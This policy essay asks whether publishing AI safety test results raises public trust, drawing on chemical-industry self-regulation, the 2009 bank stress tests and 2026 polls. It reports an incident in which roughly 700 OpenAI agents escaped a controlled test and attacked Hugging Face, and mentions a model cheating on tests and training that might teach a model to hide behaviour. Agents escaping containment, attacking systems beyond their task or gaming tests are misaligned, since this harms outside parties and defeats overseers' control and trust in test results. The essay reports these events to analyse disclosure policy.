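A one-year deadline would be far too slow for AI. Less than three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A report published a year after release might therefore describe a model that few people still used. Results need to appear by release, as SB 53 already requires for summaries.

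### Responsible Care and promises without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of good practice on health, safety and the environment. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image.

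In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government and adjusted for differences such as size and type of business. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly.

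This is strong evidence against the claim that the promises were working. It does not prove that the programme slowed anyone down, because companies chose whether to join and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Lenox explains why such programmes attract free riders. All chemical companies share the industry's reputation, so each can benefit from the others' efforts while doing little itself. A company with a bad record may gain the most from being known as a member. If nobody expels or exposes it, customers can't tell it from a member that made expensive changes.

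Chemical companies in general were getting cleaner at the time. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member could therefore have wrongly credited the programme for a real fall in its emissions. Similarly, when an AI developer says its models have become safer since it signed a pledge, the pledge may not be the reason.

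The industry later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks.

September's White House Accord requires outside checks but sets no penalty for failing them. The signatories could agree to publish each auditor's conclusion and to suspend any member that didn't fix a serious problem by a set date.

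AI pledges have not attracted the worst performers in the same way. The first companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments scored higher on disclosure than those that joined later. A group of six famous companies is also easier to watch than a large trade association.

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because a law made both publish emissions data in a common form. Nobody could yet repeat their study for AI, because researchers mostly have to use whatever each company chose to publish. If the law made AI companies publish even a few comparable figures, their voluntary promises would be easier to check.

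### The bank stress tests of 2009

Early in 2009, investors did not know which large American banks had enough capital to survive the recession. From late February to 7 May, federal supervisors examined the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time, and none of them could opt out. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech given four days after the results came out, Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke (2009) called this simultaneous review unprecedented.

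Supervisors estimated how each bank would fare over two years, both in the recession forecasters expected and in a deeper one. Suppose a bank has $50 billion of capital. In the deeper recession it would lose $60 billion but have $35 billion in earnings and reserves to absorb the losses, leaving $25 billion of capital. If supervisors want it to finish with $40 billion, it has to raise $15 billion.

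The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) published estimates of this kind for each named bank. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and Bank of America alone needed almost $34 billion. Bernanke stressed that these were "not tests of solvency", as Accounting Today's *Banks Survive Financial Stress Tests* reported. A bank that fell short still met the ordinary legal standards but needed a larger capital cushion.

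Every bank that fell short had until 8 June to write a plan and until 9 November to carry it out, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009). A bank that couldn't raise enough from investors could get capital from the Treasury. The Federal Reserve (2009) described this capital as a bridge to private capital.

By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the type of capital that absorbs losses first. Nine had covered their shortfalls, but the tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more help from the Treasury. Investors put new money into banks soon after reading exactly how much capital those banks lacked, which suggests that the bad news did not frighten them away.

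The Federal Reserve (2009) said that releasing the results helped increase public confidence. But it was judging its own programme, and bank shares had started to recover in March, two months before the results appeared. The government's promise of capital may also have reassured investors more than the results did. Because the programme combined the two, we can't tell what publication would have achieved by itself.

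The backstop also made it safer for supervisors to report shortfalls honestly. If they had announced that a bank was $34 billion short with no plan to fill the gap, its creditors might have withdrawn their money. Without a remedy, supervisors would have been tempted to find no shortfalls. Karnofsky described similar pressure on Anthropic's own tests.

AI companies could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance how to handle a failed test. A developer could keep its previous model on sale, budget for several months of repairs and tell large customers that release dates depend on the results. Finding a problem would then hurt its business much less. A government could help by testing the leading developers' models in the same period, so that no company looked worse just because it was the only one to publish.

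The repair would be harder to specify for an AI model than for a bank. A bank that is $15 billion short of capital can fix the problem by raising that amount in common equity from any source. A developer whose model attacks systems outside its task may not know why it does so or whether more training will stop it, and the training might only teach the model to hide the behaviour. The Treasury could also rescue a bank that ran into trouble, but nobody can recall a model after thieves have copied its weights.

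## Surveys and experiments on whether disclosure makes people trust AI developers

After the 2009 bank stress tests, the Federal Reserve said publishing the results had helped increase public confidence. On its policy page, Anthropic makes a similar claim about disclosing the risks of AI models, but cites no evidence. Polls from 2026 show that most Americans distrust AI companies and want them to publish their test results. But the pollsters didn't show anyone a test result, so the polls don't measure whether publication would raise trust.

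Anthropic also says that publication helps consumers make better decisions and holds companies accountable. Publication could do both while lowering trust, for example if a hospital read a worrying report and bought a different model.

### Who reads a safety report

Most people will never open a system card. In a June 2026 poll described in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 1,690 US adults were asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Fifty-six percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

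*Tech's own goal*, an article in IPS Journal, argues that most people can't assess safety claims about machine learning, so their trust depends on how they see the institutions that build and regulate it. The article compares AI with genetically modified food. By 2020 only 27% of Americans believed such food was safe, although about 88% of scientists in one survey had said it was. This example shows that good evidence isn't enough to win trust, but evidence may still have an effect, since trust might have fallen further without it. If the argument is right, a system card affects the public mainly through the journalists, officials and evaluators who read it for them.

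Business customers can ask for test results that the public never sees and write conditions into a contract. Insurers need to estimate the risk more than they need to feel confident. Suppose an insurer covers a hospital against a $100 million loss from an AI failure and puts the chance at 1% a year. It has to charge at least $1 million a year to break even. If a credible test lowers its estimate to 0.5%, that minimum falls to $500,000. If the insurer can't check the result, it has little reason to lower the premium, even if the report looks open.

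There is little public evidence of how large companies judge the AI they buy. In August 2026, Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies, reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies. According to its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 498 of them disclosed nothing on any of nine AI issues, including human oversight and preventing harm. Some of these companies may study system cards closely in private, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

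Experts and officials can check a developer's reasoning, so disclosure can either raise or lower their trust. METR mostly approved of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but a few months later it rejected one of the company's main conclusions about automated research. In both cases, METR had seen evidence that was not public.

### How much Americans trust AI companies

Pollsters ask about trust in several ways. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In June, Gallup (2026) asked about large technology companies in general. In late September, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults about the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).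 The November figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Whom people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | US companies that develop and use AI | 33% had at least some confidence |
| June | Large technology companies | 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence |
| September | Leaders of AI companies | 74% did not trust them |
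| November | Leaders of technology companies | 33% had confidence in them |

The two 33% figures come from different questions. In February, 25 of the 33 points came from people who had only "some" confidence. If Pew had counted only the two most positive answers, as Gallup does, its figure would have been 8%. In November, 4% had a great deal of confidence and 29% a fair amount, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). Comparing results from different pollsters therefore risks mistaking a difference in question wording for a shift in public opinion.

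Comparing answers to the same question is safer. When Pew Research Center asked its February question in August 2024, 32% had at least some confidence in the companies, so confidence barely changed over the next 18 months. In that time the European Union published its code of practice, California's SB 53 took effect, and the leading developers kept publishing system cards. The public may not have noticed any of this, or disclosure may have raised trust a little while bad news lowered it by the same amount.

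Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Morning Consult, which tracks opinions of brands, also saw trust in the AI industry decline after a peak in October 2025. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) adds that AI use kept rising as trust declined. Rising sales are therefore poor evidence that customers trust a developer.

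People outside the United States also express distrust. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 43% thought current regulation was adequate (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*). But the 46% figure measures trust in AI systems, and someone can trust a chatbot to correct their spelling while distrusting the company that made it. KPMG also has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI.

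### Who should test, and who should decide

Verasight found that 89% of Americans wanted a law requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted an independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk.

The wording probably made support for disclosure look firmer than it is. The published answers ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and added up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as unsure. The question also didn't include a trade-off. Quinnipiac's did, and a large majority still wanted companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development, Claims Journal reports.

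Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, polled Republican voters on AI testing in May 2026. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted companies to release the technology without testing it first. The group campaigns for AI safeguards, but making people choose between options measures support better than asking whether they like a single proposal.

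People agree much less about who should be in charge:

- **Government or company.** When the two disagree about safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents would generally give the government the final say and 16% the companies. The other 35% weren't sure.
- **Kind of overseer.** Asked who should monitor AI safety, 23% of Just Capital's respondents chose an agency like the Food and Drug Administration and 18% chose a coalition of AI companies. Among people who use AI every day, 29% chose the coalition. (Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily users, but the 18% listed beside it is its figure for everyone.)
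- **Scientists or companies.** When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of very advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

A government test wouldn't automatically reassure people either. In a February Pew Research Center survey, only 25% of respondents had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% who had some confidence in the companies. Many people seem to think the government should have the final say but doubt that it would use that power well.

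### Wanting tests and trusting the results

People may support AI testing because they distrust developers, just as someone can support restaurant inspections because they suspect that kitchens are dirty. A published failure would then confirm what they already feared. A poll showing 89% support for disclosure is good evidence that a disclosure law would be popular, but weak evidence of how readers would feel about a company after reading its report.

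Distrust can't explain all of the support, though. Young adults have unusually little trust in businesses that use AI, yet Verasight found that 47% of adults under 30 strongly supported compulsory disclosure, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over.

People may also discount safety measures that a company proposes itself. In a Verasight survey, only 9% of adults thought the regulations AI companies had suggested for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. A developer that voluntarily publishes its results may face the same suspicion, especially if the results are good.

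Just Capital came closer to asking about trust directly. On 18 August 2026 it surveyed 1,000 adults online about slowing or pausing AI development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. Of those surveyed, 72% supported this, and 55% said it would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of daily users. But respondents were predicting their reaction to a slowdown, and a slower release with a bad test result might not increase their trust. The sample also wasn't random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

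### What an experiment would have to measure

An experiment can show people a result and see how they respond, but it has to involve the right kind of disclosure. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in a series of experiments that people had less trust in someone who admitted using AI for their work. That result is sometimes relevant to a consultant or a teacher, but a developer that publishes safety tests is telling customers how its product behaved, not admitting that it used AI.

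Two of the studies from outside AI suggest that a clear, standard result can change what people do. In the laboratory game run by Jin and colleagues, many players were too trusting when a partner stayed silent. In the study with Yelp, showing hygiene scores made people less willing to buy from low-scoring restaurants. Neither study involved a report as complicated as a system card.

A direct test could assign adults at random to six groups. Everyone would read about the same invented AI developer, and each group would also see one of the following:

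1. No safety information
2. A label saying that an auditor has approved the model, with no details
3. The developer's own report of tests that went well
4. The developer's own report of a serious failure
5. The third group's report, attributed to an independent evaluator
6. The fourth group's report, attributed to an independent evaluator

Comparing the third and fifth groups would show whether people trust good news more when it comes from an outsider. Comparing the fourth and sixth would show whether a company damages itself less by admitting a failure than by letting someone else reveal it.

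Trust means accepting a risk, so the researchers should give participants something to lose. They could pay each participant $5 and let them stake some of it on the developer's model completing a task without breaking its instructions. If 33% of people stake money when they see no safety information and 38% do after reading a report, the experiment needs about 1,430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six groups would need about 8,600 people, which is more than most of the polls above surveyed, but a large developer could afford it.

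The average level of trust would be the wrong measure of success. These invented results show why.

| What people see | Trust a developer with a sound model | Trust a developer with an unsafe model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety information | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Approval label from a lax auditor | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Detailed, honest report | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The label raises average trust by 12 points, but it raises trust in both developers equally, so it misleads everyone who relies on the unsafe one. The detailed report lowers average trust by 3 points and creates a 20-point gap in trust between the two developers. The report is much better if the aim is for people to trust trustworthy developers, although a company that tracked only its average rating would choose the label.

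One short experiment wouldn't show whether trust builds up over several years of honest reports, or how business customers behave. A cloud company that sells several developers' models could test both by showing a standard safety summary to a random half of its business customers and comparing what the two halves bought over the following year.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first. OpenAI's detailed account of the incident is the most prominent one a developer has published so far about a serious failure in its own testing.

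OpenAI's earlier statements had not prepared people for a model to attack another company. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI had assured the public that it kept experimental models under constant oversight. Readers of METR's June report on how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated had some warning, but those who expected a model to cheat on a test would not necessarily have expected such an attack.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research published the results of their own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also covers what OpenAI had still not disclosed. METR found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, far more than the one or two suggested by earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's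 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. This finding is a strong argument for outside investigations, whatever effect it had on OpenAI's reputation.

Officials responded more visibly than the public did. Claims Journal reports that the hack and other security breaches increased the pressure on President Trump's hands-off approach to AI. Members of both parties proposed new safety bills, six companies signed the White House Accord in September, and California sued OpenAI in November.

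General opinion of AI hardly changed. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, two months after the attack, the figure was 53%. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

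NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports a margin of error of 3 points for the September poll. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance.

Other polls taken after the incident show widespread worry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), and 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Without earlier answers to the same questions, these figures don't show how much the incident contributed to this worry.

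There is even less evidence on customers. Just Capital conducted its August survey after the attack but before the reports. Even among people who used AI every day, 78% supported a slowdown or pause, compared with 72% of all adults.

### Why the incident can't settle the question

Even a large change in the polls would be hard to interpret, because people learned about the attack and about OpenAI's disclosures over the same few weeks. What a pollster observes is a total:

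change in trust = effect of the incident + effect of the disclosure + effect of everything else

Suppose trust in OpenAI fell from 30% to 26%, and only the attack and OpenAI's disclosures affected it. The attack might have lowered trust by 4 points while the disclosures had no effect. Or the attack might have lowered it by 10 points, with the disclosures raising it by 6. Or the attack might have lowered it by 1 point and the detailed reports by another 3, because people learned from them how bad the attack had been. The poll fits all three explanations, which have conflicting implications for the next company that has to decide what to publish.

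Many other things mattered. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the danger of human extinction, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Candidates were campaigning on data centres and electricity prices. Opinion was also changing before July, as the decline in Morning Consult's figures shows.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. The summer interviews ended on 19 July, before most people could have heard that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68% between the two rounds, which could be chance. If the centre interviews these people again, it can measure how each person's view changed after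 the attack.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of adults conducted from 5 July to 1 August. The researchers could compare people who answered before the news broke with those who answered afterwards, as long as the two groups were otherwise similar. To isolate the effect of the August reports, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before and just after 26 August. Even then, the poll couldn't separate the effect of OpenAI's own report from that of the outside review, since both came out on the same day.

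### Does candour earn trust or punish the candid?

Supporters of disclosure often argue that a company that admits its failures will earn trust over time. Sceptics reply that it will get bad press while rivals that disclose less look safe. Both can happen at once. In a hypothetical case, two developers each release 100 models, and 30 of each developer's models have a serious problem. One developer reports 24 of its 30 problems and the other reports 6.

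| | Candid developer | Quiet developer |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious problem | 30 | 30 |
| Problems reported | 24 | 6 |
| Models with a clean report | 76 | 94 |
| Clean reports that hide a problem | 6 of 76 (8%) | 24 of 94 (26%) |

Someone who counts headlines will think the candid developer is four times as dangerous as the other, although the two are equally safe. The candid developer's clean reports are far more reassuring to a reader who knows how often each developer admits its problems. Candour therefore builds trust with readers who keep track of a company's record and can check it. Evaluators, regulators and large customers are more likely to do this than people who see an occasional news story.

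Even experts can't tell how much a company leaves out unless someone finds the problems it didn't report, as METR did when it counted the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If outsiders investigate only the companies that invite them in, a developer that discloses little keeps a better reputation than one that discloses more. Surprise inspections of every developer would make it riskier to hide problems, and so make disclosure more worthwhile.

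OpenAI's experience only partly supports the sceptics. California used the company's own disclosures in its lawsuit, but it also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The disclosure wasn't entirely voluntary either, because the agents had broken into another company, which had its own reasons to find out what happened and tell people. A fairer test would be a case where a developer reported a serious failure that nobody else could have discovered.

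It's also unclear whether developers that stay silent avoid losing trust when a rival admits a failure. Most pollsters ask about AI companies as a group, and the public may blame them as a group too. Suppose one of five developers admits a failure, and the resulting scandal lowers trust in each of the five by 2 points. The developer that admitted the failure has gained nothing by being honest, and the other four now have a reason to discourage it from doing so again.

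The penalty would be smaller if developers also published how many tests they ran. Eighty escapes in 1,000 tests would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might mean that a company looks unusually hard for problems. A reader who sees only the 80 can't tell these cases apart, and will probably think worse of the company than of one that didn't count its escapes.

Pollsters could find out whether candour helped or hurt OpenAI by asking about each company separately. Morning Consult already runs 700 to 5,000 surveys a month for each brand in each country it covers, according to Laughlin. It could check whether OpenAI lost more trust than its rivals after the attack in July, and whether the gap grew or shrank after the reports in August.
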